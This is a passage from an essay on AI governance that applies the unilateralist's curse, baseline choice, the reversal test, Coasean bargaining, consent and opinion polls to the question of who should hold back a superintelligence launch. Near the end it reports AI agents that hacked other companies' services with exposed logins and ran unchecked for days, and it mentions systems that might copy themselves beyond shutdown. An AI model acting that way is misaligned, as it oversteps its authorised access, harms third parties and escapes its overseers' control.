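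Humanity also differs from a single patient because its members have conflicting interests. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Under his formula, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 10 years would do best with a launch in about four months, while someone who expects another 60 would do best to wait almost 13 years. They can agree on every fact and still want different dates, so whoever sets the date favours one of them over the other.

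Bostrom's argument weakens one defence of interveners. Someone who blocks a launch cannot claim to leave everyone as they were, because people who might have lived will die during the delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, although even a successful superintelligence could not have prevented all of those deaths.

But that does not entitle a developer to choose for everyone instead. Häggström, who wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, points out that the paper never mentions consent. A surgeon who shows that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs permission to perform it, especially when others dispute the surgeon's estimate of the risk.

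The unilateralist's curse also applies to launch dates. Suppose three developers accept Bostrom's basic model and agree that research cuts the risk by 10% a year, but estimate today's risk at 5%, 50% and 80%. The first would launch now, the second in 9.4 years and the third in 13.8. If each acts on its own estimate, the first launches now and the other two never get the delay they thought necessary. Under the principle of conformity, the first developer should suspect that it wants to launch first because it has underestimated the risk.

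## How the choice of baseline decides who must hold back

Every argument for restraint starts from a baseline, the situation someone treats as the default. Preserving the baseline looks like leaving things alone, so only departures from it look like actions. Critics usually start from a world without superintelligence, while developers who fear their rivals start from a world in which someone will launch it anyway.

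Suppose a developer has finished a powerful system and an official can forbid its release. Each judges the launch separately, with the usual errors. If the launch counts as the step, the world without it has a value of zero. The launch goes ahead only when both judge it to be good, which happens 71% of the time if it is good (V = +1) and 2.5% of the time if it is harmful (V = −1).

If the halt is the step instead, the world with the system released has a value of zero. Halting a good system is then worth −1, and halting a harmful one is worth +1. Good systems are halted 29% of the time and harmful ones 97.5% of the time. The system is released exactly as often as before, and only the person who seems to be acting has changed. The developer, who was gambling on one favourable estimate when the launch was the step, now seems to be carrying on as usual. The official, who was leaving the world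 as it was, now seems to be denying everyone a benefit because of one unfavourable estimate.

People respond strongly to such changes of description. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) recounts an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that would kill 600 people. Some subjects could save 200 people for certain or take a one in three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Other subjects faced the same choice, but with the certain option described as 400 people dying, and only 22% chose it. The first description uses everyone's death as the baseline, while the second uses everyone's survival. Credit card companies once used the same effect when they lobbied to have the gap between cash and card prices called a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge".

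### A two-sided example

The odds of a launch do depend on who can settle the matter. Suppose any of five developers can launch and any of five interveners can try to block it. All ten want the best outcome, and each judges the launch independently, with errors as in the one-sided model. Without vetoes, a launch worth +1 happens nearly 100% of the time and a launch worth −1 happens 58% of the time.

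If every veto works, the good launch happens only 42% of the time, because one mistaken intervener is enough to stop it. The harmful launch almost never happens, since all five interveners would have to miss the danger. If each attempted veto works only one time in ten, the good launch happens about 92% of the time and the harmful launch about 37%.

When good and harmful launches are equally common, having no vetoes and having vetoes that always work both lead to mistakes in about 29% of cases. Nearly all the mistakes are harmful launches without vetoes, and missed opportunities with vetoes that always work. In this example, vetoes that work about one time in three lead to the fewest mistakes, 17% of cases.

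Now suppose that only one side holds back. Either a developer launches only if its estimate is above +1, the threshold that Bostrom and colleagues derive for four actors, or an intervener blocks only if its estimate is below −1.

| How often vetoes work | Who holds back | Good launch happens | Harmful launch happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | No one | 42% | almost never |
| Always | Developers | 41% | almost never |
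| Always | Interveners | 89% | 2% |
| One time in ten | No one | 92% | 37% |
| One time in ten | Developers | 89% | 7% |
| One time in ten | Interveners | 99% | 45% |

The side that needs restraint is the one that can easily act alone and whose action is final, regardless of what people call the default. When every veto works, caution among the developers achieves nothing, but caution among the interveners more than doubles the number of good launches and lets very few harmful ones through. When vetoes seldom work, the developers' caution prevents most of the harmful launches with little downside, while the interveners' caution slightly increases the total number of mistakes.

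Most attempts to stop AI developers have looked more like the weak veto. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. A government that could halt every developer at once would have something much closer to the certain veto, and its officials would have more reason to doubt their own fears.

The number of people who can try to stop a launch matters, as well as how likely each is to succeed. A hundred people who each have a 5% chance of stopping it are together about as powerful as five whose vetoes always work.

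### Four possible baselines

The example shows where caution would do the most good if everyone knew who could stop whom, but not who should have to justify themselves when neither side can prove its case. People usually answer that second question by appealing to one of four baselines.

| Baseline | What counts as the default | Who must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The present state of the world | No superintelligence exists | The developer |
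| The forecast if no one interferes | Someone launches | The intervener, or a developer who stops alone |
| What people are entitled to | Everyone's rights remain intact | Whoever would infringe a right |
| What the law permits | Anyone may do what is lawful | Whoever lacks permission or legal authority |

### The present state of the world

The world as it is seems a natural baseline, and against it a launch needs a justification that a refusal to launch does not. The strong precautionary principle makes this a rule. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity, even where science has not fully established that the activity does harm. Saunders applies much the same rule to AI by demanding overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.

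The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a rule against creating risks "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the rule forbids them all. For AI, it would forbid a launch, a ban on launching and a pause by one company, since each might lead to deaths.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss from the present state more than a missed gain of the same size. They tend to see nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. They worry more about hazards that come easily to mind, so plane crashes alarm them more than heat waves. They also neglect the indirect effects of regulation. A critic who counts the victims of a possible AI catastrophe but not the people who will die of old age in the meantime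 may be making several of these mistakes.

Caution about AI may still be right. Sunstein accepts that even a small chance of disaster can justify expensive precautions, such as those against terrorism, and that regulators need not wait for certainty. Launching and delaying can both be risky without being equally risky. Someone who compares them and finds launching worse has a reason to wait that does not depend on giving the status quo special weight.

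People can also disagree about which moment counts as the present. A developer that released a system overnight could claim the next morning that the system was now part of the status quo, and that anyone who withdrew it would be interfering. American courts face this problem when they consider a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the status quo until a trial. Many define the status quo as the "last uncontested status" before the dispute.

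In *GoTo.com v. Walt Disney*, for example, a search company sued Disney for using a logo that resembled its own. In 2000 the appeals court took the status quo to be the situation before Disney adopted the logo. Otherwise nobody could obtain this kind of order once the offending conduct had begun.

By this test, neither side can create a new baseline by moving first, whether with a hasty launch or a hasty order to stop. But the baseline depends on what the dispute is about. If it is about whether anyone may build superintelligence, the last uncontested status is a world in which nobody was seriously trying. If it is about whether officials may stop a company from selling software, the last uncontested status is a world in which companies sold it without asking. Courts use the test only to decide what should happen until they have heard the evidence, so it does not support a permanent ban or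 a permanent right to launch.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised a way to check whether people prefer the current situation merely because it is current. They describe a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had a very reliable supply, 60% wanted to keep it and 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58% wanted to keep their service and 6% preferred the more reliable one.

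Under the reversal test, someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity must consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think both changes would make things worse, they need to explain why the present level is better than those nearby. Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity with many possible values will have only a few such levels, so it would be a coincidence if the world were already at one of them. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human intelligence, and many people who object to raising it would also object to lowering it, but cannot say why the current average is ideal.

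The pace of AI research is such a quantity. Andreessen wrote that any slowing would cause deaths, so he presumably thinks that going faster would save lives, and he passes the test. Yudkowsky and Soares also pass, since they want much less of this research than there is now. Passing clears them only of status quo bias and does not show that either side is right.

People with more moderate views have more to explain. An executive who rejects a slowdown but would not want the whole industry to speed up must explain why the current pace is the right one. Competition cannot be the whole answer, because it explains why one company would not slow down alone but not why everyone should keep the current pace. Likewise, a campaigner who opposes more capable systems but would not withdraw the existing ones must explain why capabilities should stop at their current level.

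Bostrom and Ord allow several answers. One is the burden of switching, which may justify the United States in keeping its old units even if metric ones are better. The campaigner could similarly say that withdrawing existing systems would disrupt the lives of people who rely on them. A second answer is that moving to stronger systems is risky, since today's may be much safer, as Hubinger believes.

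An appeal to the unknown is not enough for this purpose, because a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. Bostrom and Ord accept risk as a reason for keeping things as they are only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. The campaigner, like the developer, therefore has to argue about how dangerous the next systems would be.

The test is also less useful for a launch than for the pace of research. Bostrom and Ord designed it for quantities that vary continuously, and they note that it gives a less definite result when the change is very large. A huge increase and a huge reduction could plausibly both be worse than the present. Someone can oppose a sudden jump to superintelligence without believing that today's level of capability is exactly right.

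Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test extends their reversal test by separating two meanings of "status quo", the present level of something and what will happen if nobody intervenes. Imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly reduce everyone's intelligence, and that a safe, permanent gene therapy would make up for the loss. Most people would want the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless someone adds more of it. Hardly anyone would want to add more. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without being poisoned first, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for taking it even in a world with no poison.

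Suppose an earthquake destroys enough chip factories to halve the pace of AI research, but governments keep up the old pace with subsidies. When the factories reopen, research will go faster than before the earthquake unless the subsidies end. Anyone who would support the subsidies, and would keep them after the factories reopen, has a reason to favour faster research today.

In the opposite case, AI systems start to accelerate AI research, and governments introduce rules to hold it to the old pace. If the acceleration later fades, research will be slower than it was originally unless governments repeal the rules. Someone who would support the rules, and would still keep them after the acceleration fades, has a reason to favour slower research today. Someone who would keep both the subsidies and the rules has given conflicting answers, one favouring faster research and the other slower, and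 is probably going along with whatever is already in place.

An acceleration of this sort may have begun, given how much of OpenAI's research its agents already do. If it continues, research will speed up unless someone intervenes, so a person who wants things to stay as they are will have to choose between keeping the present pace and leaving research alone.

### The forecast if no one interferes

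Developers who say a rival will launch anyway, like the players in Tan's race, are using that forecast as their baseline. Against that baseline, an intervener seems to be the one who changes what happens.

A forecast about people's behaviour depends on whose choices it treats as fixed. If each of five developers expects one of the other four to launch, each can say that its own launch makes little difference. All five may be right about the others, but there would be no launch if they all held back. "What will happen if no one interferes" therefore describes one developer's situation much better than the group's, or that of a government with power over all of them.

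Forecasts can also be manipulated. *The Problem of Social Cost*, by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year, three destroy $6 and four destroy $10. If the rancher would otherwise keep three steers, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year for a reduction to two, and up to $6 for the removal of the whole herd. If the farmer expects a herd of four or more, the farmer would pay up to $9, because a fence would cost that much a year. A rancher can therefore gain by enlarging the herd and then accepting money to shrink it.

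In the same way, a developer could announce a much larger training run and later offer to return to its original plans as a concession. Coase thought such manoeuvres would affect how much the farmer paid but not how many cattle the rancher ended up keeping. With AI, they may also affect how fast developers end up going, because an inflated announcement can lead rivals to speed up, and those rivals may not slow down again when the first developer does.

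Coase's main result is that the legal starting point determines who ends up richer, but not how much meat and grain the rancher and farmer produce. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping a third steer means paying the farmer $3. If he is not liable, keeping it means giving up the $3 the farmer would have paid him to remove it. The third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd will be the same size.

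That resembles the case of the developer and the official, where a new baseline changed who had to justify themselves but not the odds. However, Coase's result holds only if bargaining costs nothing. The rancher and the farmer can negotiate directly, but eight billion people cannot each negotiate with five AI developers about how much risk to accept. When people cannot negotiate a better arrangement, the starting point can determine what happens as well as who pays.

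### What people are entitled to

Coase calls harm "reciprocal" because preventing harm to one party harms the other. One of his examples is a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed the work of a doctor next door. Stopping the noise would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, and the noise is a problem only because the two are neighbours. Coase argues that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. On this view, a launch harms the people it endangers and a ban harms the people the launch would have helped, so saying that one side "causes" the harm does not settle what to do.

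His example of a smoky factory shows what can go wrong if the polluter always has to give way. The smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could prevent it for $90, and the residents could avoid it for $40 by moving or taking other precautions. If the factory has to pay a tax equal to the damage, it will spend the $90, although the residents could have dealt with the problem for $50 less.

For some AI risks, the people exposed may be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer can. If a new system makes hacking easier, it might cost less for banks and hospitals to improve their security than for the developer to hold the system back for years. But potential victims can't protect themselves from extinction, so the only people who can take precautions against it are those who build the systems and those who can stop them.

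Many philosophers would object more fundamentally, because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, see no moral difference between the two, but almost all their opponents do. Without the distinction, there would be no moral objection to bombing innocent civilians whenever that minimized the total deaths in a war, and failing to save children from malnutrition and measles would be as bad as killing them.

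If killing is worse than letting die, that favours restraint by developers, because a launch that goes wrong kills people, whereas never launching only lets people die of existing diseases. But an intervener who blocks a launch may be doing more than allowing those deaths. Holding back a lifeguard is much worse than just watching someone drown, and a developer who believes that a launch would save millions of lives could say that blocking it is like holding back the lifeguard.

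This comparison works only if the rescue is reasonably safe. If the lifeguard's boat might run down everyone else in the water, a bystander could be right to hold it back. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone is more like that dangerous rescue, although it endangers the same people it might save. The intervener's position therefore depends on how dangerous the launch is, which the two sides dispute.

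The distinction between doing and allowing harm also doesn't determine how much worse it is to do harm. Suppose that everyone who died during a year's delay, about 0.8% of the world's population, would have been saved by launching a year earlier. If all deaths count equally, the delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If causing a death is five times as bad as allowing one, a cut of about 0.16 points is enough. A person can accept the distinction and still favour an early launch if further delay would make the system hardly any safer.

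Rights also conflict, because people plausibly have a right not to face a serious risk of death without their consent, and researchers and companies have some right to pursue their work. A right against all risk would rule out driving, so the question is how much risk one person may impose on another. Moral philosophers have not agreed on a limit, and in practice legislators and courts usually have to set one.

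### What the law permits

The law gives a more definite answer than the other baselines, and obeying it is one way to follow the principle of conformity. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that this can mean deferring to a biased procedure.

A developer that needs no licence can launch legally, but a campaigner who blocks its doors is probably breaking the law. Directors and regulators who stay within their powers have a stronger legal position than the campaigner. Under this legal baseline, most outsiders must hold back, however dangerous the launch may be.

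Legislators can change the baseline. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, and a news release carried by Targeted News Service described the bill's subject as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that the bill would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. A developer that released one without approval would then be the party acting alone, and an official who withheld approval would be leaving the default in place, even though the technology and its dangers would be the same as the day before the Act took effect.

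The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from members of the House of Representatives, would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If officials do nothing, a release they have the power to block can go ahead, whereas one that needs their approval cannot.

Suppose that any of five developers can propose a launch and that one regulator judges it, with everyone's errors as before. If the regulator always reaches a decision, a good launch goes ahead 84% of the time and a harmful one 9% of the time, whether the law treats silence as approval or refusal. Now suppose that the regulator runs out of time or staff in a quarter of cases. The figures fall to 63% and 7% if silence counts as refusal, and rise to 88% and 21% if it counts as approval. The legal default matters most when the regulator is overworked, which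 is likely if new models keep arriving quickly.

The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations to assess the models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Such an arrangement could bring the curse back, depending on its details. If a developer could choose among five verifiers and needed only one favourable report, a harmful system would pass 58% of the time. If it needed all five, a good system would fail 58% of the time. A law that moves the burden of proof to the developer therefore still has to specify how many evaluators must accept the proof.

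Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so American developers may already face something close to a licensing rule in practice. But Congress has not passed the bill, and an American law would not make approval the default for a developer in China. Nor can we tell from existing law whether Congress should pass the bill. Developers who object that the Act would interfere with a lawful business take today's law as their baseline, while supporters who call an unapproved release reckless already use the rule they want Congress to adopt.

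## Whose judgement counts

Whether someone is acting unilaterally depends on the group they are said to defy. All the leading AI developers are trying to build more capable systems, so among them a developer that stops is the exception. But if the group is everyone who could be killed by launching such a system, the majority may want the developers to stop. Under the principle of conformity, actors should defer to the group, but they can't apply the principle until someone decides who belongs to that group.

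### The able and the affected

Bostrom and colleagues propose a voting rule that counts only those capable of taking the step. For a launch, that would mean a handful of companies and perhaps a few states. The paper considers widening the vote to everyone competent to judge the step, or to everyone it would affect. In one example, two of the three actors who could take a step favour it, but it would affect millions of other people, nearly all of whom think it harmful. The paper concedes that a vote among the millions might seem morally preferable, but leaves the question open.

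A vote of the able can also be misleading about the facts, because it leaves out people who could have acquired the ability to act but decided early on that acting was a bad idea. Suppose that a hundred rich companies consider building superintelligence, that it would be harmful (V = −1), and that their errors are as before. About sixteen wrongly favour it and set up laboratories. If superintelligence would be good (V = +1), about eighty-four do. A vote among the companies with laboratories is unanimous in both cases. The useful evidence is the number of companies that declined, which the vote leaves out. Resignations over safety, such as those that KSL.com describes in *'Gambling with our lives'*, similarly remove objectors from the vote.

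Bostrom and colleagues say that counting only the judgement of people able to act is practical because those people are often easy to identify. They may also know things that outsiders cannot safely learn. In a note to their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air. Outsiders would have to learn the method to judge whether to publish it, and by then it would no longer be secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine how people who knew the method would vote. AI developers have a weaker excuse for leaving outsiders out. They may need to keep some security weaknesses secret, but they can describe the risks of a launch without revealing how to build the system.

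The paper also gives a reason to deny a vote to some of those able to act. If four of five nations agree to obey a vote on cooling the planet, and the fifth will go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote. By the same reasoning, a developer or campaigner who would ignore the result of a vote on a launch, and go ahead with it or try to block it anyway, has a weak claim to a vote.

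Conformity within a small group can also strengthen that group against everyone else. The 2013 draft gives the example of a criminal cartel that any of its bosses could destroy by leaving. If each boss deferred to the others, the cartel would last longer and society would be worse off. A rule that AI developers should defer only to one another would likewise make it harder for any of them to stop while the others continued.

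### Ellsberg's two groups

Bostrom and colleagues use Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers to show that counting more people's opinions can turn a minority view into a majority one. Among officials with access to the papers, Ellsberg was probably in a small minority. They point out in the 2013 draft that the people likely to value the leak most, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, could not have leaked the papers themselves. If their opinions count, Ellsberg may have acted with the majority.

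The draft says only that "perhaps" many outsiders would have voted for the leak. Nobody could have asked them properly without revealing what the papers contained. This makes the argument easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine that outsiders would agree with them. OpenAI's directors could have told themselves that the public supported them even though the staff did not. A developer can assume that the patients its system might cure would vote for a launch. Anyone who claims the support of a wider group should have some evidence of it.

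### Asking for permission

Some critics want developers to obtain people's actual agreement. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in his car whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did at least ask them, and Häggström complains that Sam Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

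Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but Häggström doubts that this requirement can be extended to projects that affect everyone. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit such projects, but that without a veto people could not opt out, so there would be no informed consent. Individual vetoes would create a spoiler case with eight billion actors. Even if each person had only a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone agreed would be about one in 3,000.

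Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his later essay on Bostrom, he suggests a minimum of a solid majority of the world's population. The size of the majority matters. If five people whose errors are independent vote on a launch, requiring four votes instead of three cuts the chance of approving a harmful launch from 3% to 0.3%, but raises the chance of rejecting a good one from 3% to 18%.

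People can use AI more while approving of it less, which weakens a reply developers might make, that people already consent by using their products. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) reports that Americans' use of AI rose while their views of it became more negative. Gallup (2026) likewise reports that young adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it. Someone who uses a chatbot at work has not agreed to the launch of a far more dangerous system. Giving up the chatbot would not protect them from that launch, and people who have never used a chatbot would face the same risk.

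It is harder to justify binding the people who want a launch. In medicine, one patient's refusal does not stop another from having the operation, because each operation endangers only the person who chose it. A launch would put everyone at risk, so either those who want it or those who refuse it must give way. A majority vote disappoints fewer people, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. Healthy voters could deny dying ones their only chance of a cure, or a majority could accept a risk that a minority finds intolerable.

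People may also agree to one launch without agreeing to a series. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

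Elected governments regularly accept risks for their citizens, as when they license nuclear power stations, so they could perhaps consent to a launch. But the American government represents only about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would face the danger without having had a vote. A government may not reflect its own citizens' wishes either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. An election gives a president the legal authority to make that choice, but it is weak evidence that voters agreed to this risk.

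### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent.

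The rule gives both scientists and the public a collective veto. It also makes the ban the default, so undecided people count against a launch. If a ban instead needed strong public support, they would count in favour of a launch.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive because it does not explain how a ban would work. He argued that without worldwide coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous. He said he would have kept quiet about a simple call never to build it, but he objected to the promise to lift the ban once the technology was safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue in the meantime.

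Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that people can reject a goal before they agree on how to prevent it. But some body would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus and the public had been persuaded, and it would be deciding for everyone. The signatures do not show which body, if any, the signatories would trust to decide.

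### What Americans tell pollsters

The institute published its own poll with the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The institute reported that 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo.

The same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, as Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The two polls covered different groups and asked about different things, so the drop from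 64% to 58% does not show that opposition is falling.

Pollsters with no campaign to support get similar results when they ask about the pace of AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 17 to 23 February in which 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. OpenAI revealed between the two surveys that its agents had hacked other companies, but the majority already existed in February, so that news probably did not create it.

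Support for stopping AI depends much more on the wording. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for what the country's AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. A campaigner can report that 77% want to slow or stop, and a developer that 70% did not choose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence. Many people who choose a slowdown from several options may still support a ban when the alternative is to reject it.

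Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The alternatives offered matter a lot here, because few people oppose being careful and most developers would say that they already are.

People may want AI to slow down for reasons other than extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own. That is a good reason to vote for a slowdown, but it is weak evidence about whether a launch would be catastrophic. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each person estimates what is best for everyone, whereas poll respondents can say what they want for themselves.

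### What a poll can justify

On this evidence, a developer that builds superintelligence is defying most Americans, even if it is doing what its competitors do. The polls rebut any claim that the public has agreed to the project, and they give legislators a democratic reason to restrict it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

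But a poll does not authorise a private person to enforce the majority's view. Someone who opposes superintelligence may also oppose blockades, sabotage or an international body with the power to inspect every data centre. Nor can a poll replace the informed election that Häggström wants, because respondents answer in seconds, without hearing both sides, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong. Elections have a different weakness, because voters must choose between parties with many other policies. In the September survey, 39% trusted neither main party to do a good job on AI.

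All these polls also surveyed only Americans. People in poorer countries might fear that a few foreign companies will control the technology, or they might have more to gain from better medicine. Until someone asks them, neither side can claim to speak for most of the world's people.

### AI researchers

If only competent judges could vote, researchers would be the obvious choice. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is striking because the field should attract enthusiasts, but worried researchers may be more willing to answer a survey about risk.

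A researcher who expects rivals to carry on can support an industry-wide slowdown but oppose one developer stopping alone, without contradiction. Many of the AI employees who petitioned the American government in July 2026 apparently held this view.

The survey's narrow majority for slowing down falls short of a scientific consensus that superintelligence would be dangerous, and even further short of a consensus that developers can build it safely, so the statement's first condition is unmet. But someone who thinks a ban needs a consensus about the danger could conclude from the same survey that development should continue. Researchers may also know better than most people how a system behaves, but they have no special authority on how much risk others should accept.

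### How many separate judgements?

Large numbers of people provide less evidence than they seem to if they all rely on the same sources. Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote reduces shared bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n people's estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

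n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If people's judgements have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten independent judges, and adding millions more hardly helps. If the correlation is 0.5, five people are worth fewer than two.

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also weaken the case for trusting a majority. In the original model, if five developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, the chance that at least one takes a harmful step (V = −1) falls from 58% to 41%, but the chance that a majority wrongly approves the step rises from 3% to 11%. The vote is still better than one person's judgement, which is wrong 16% of the time, and according to the 2013 draft, majority voting can tolerate some correlation. However, even if all eight billion people voted, with the same correlation between their errors, the majority would be wrong about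 8% of the time, more often than a majority of five independent judges.

Developers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. If good and harmful launches are equally common and five independent judges all favour one, the odds are about 4,000 to 1 that it is good. With a correlation of 0.5, the odds fall to about 40 to 1, and if the judges always make the same errors, they are only about 5 to 1. The leading companies have much in common. Häggström points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI all began partly out of distrust of a rival, and he thinks the companies also share the belief that someone else will build superintelligence if they do not. If that belief is wrong, the companies are probably all making the same error.

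Critics also share sources. Häggström traces the case that superintelligence would pursue dangerous goals mainly to theoretical work by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and to more recent experiments in which AI systems misbehaved. People convinced by the same theory do not each provide a separate reason to believe it. The experiments are better evidence, since other researchers can repeat them. The signatures on the statement are not independent either, because people could see which famous names were already on it. Still, Bannon and Rice are unlikely to share political biases, so their agreement counts for more than that of two close allies.

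*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. If that also happens at the leading developers, an executive who hears no objections may mistake silence for agreement, and so may each worker who is hiding doubts. A company would learn more by asking its staff to write down their estimates privately before meetings.

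## Which mistakes can be undone

Even a fair vote among well-informed people sometimes goes wrong, so it also matters whether anyone can undo the result. In the original model, at least one of five actors takes a harmful step (V = −1) 58% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.58. If others can spot the harm and reverse the step after a tenth of the damage is done, the expected loss falls to about 0.06, even though the actors' judgment is no better.

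The case for restraint is therefore strongest when one party can take a step alone, others cannot stop it in time, and nobody can reverse it.

| Side | Step | Can one party do it alone? | Can others stop it in time? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training a system internally | Yes | Seldom, as outsiders may not know of it | Mostly, if the system stays contained |
| Developer | Releasing a hosted system | Yes, unless the law requires approval | Yes, often within hours | Mostly |
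| Developer | Publishing a model's weights | Yes | Only before publication | No |
| Developer | Launching a system no one can switch off | Yes | Only before the launch | No |
| Intervener | Protesting in public | Yes | Yes, and the developer can ignore it | Mostly |
| Intervener | Bringing a lawsuit | Only a court can grant what it asks for | Yes, by contesting it | Usually, on appeal |
| Intervener | Passing a statute | No | Yes, while legislators debate it | Yes, but repeal needs a new majority |
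| Intervener | Issuing a government order | Yes | Seldom before it takes effect | Yes, if officials or judges lift it soon |
| Intervener | Banning superintelligence worldwide | No | Yes, a major power can refuse to join | In principle, but the ban may entrench itself |
| Intervener | Attacking a rival state's AI project | Yes | Perhaps not | No, if people die or a war begins |

A hosted system runs on the company's own computers and answers customers' requests over the internet, so the company can withdraw it by shutting it off. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can run a copy, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

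A company can stop an internal training run and delete the result, but that doesn't undo anything the model has already done outside the company. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). On the way, they used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. OpenAI could shut the agents down but could not undo what they had done on other people's computers.

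Developers accept that a launch might be impossible to undo. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A developer may not know before launch whether it can switch a system off, because a system it expects to host safely might copy itself elsewhere.

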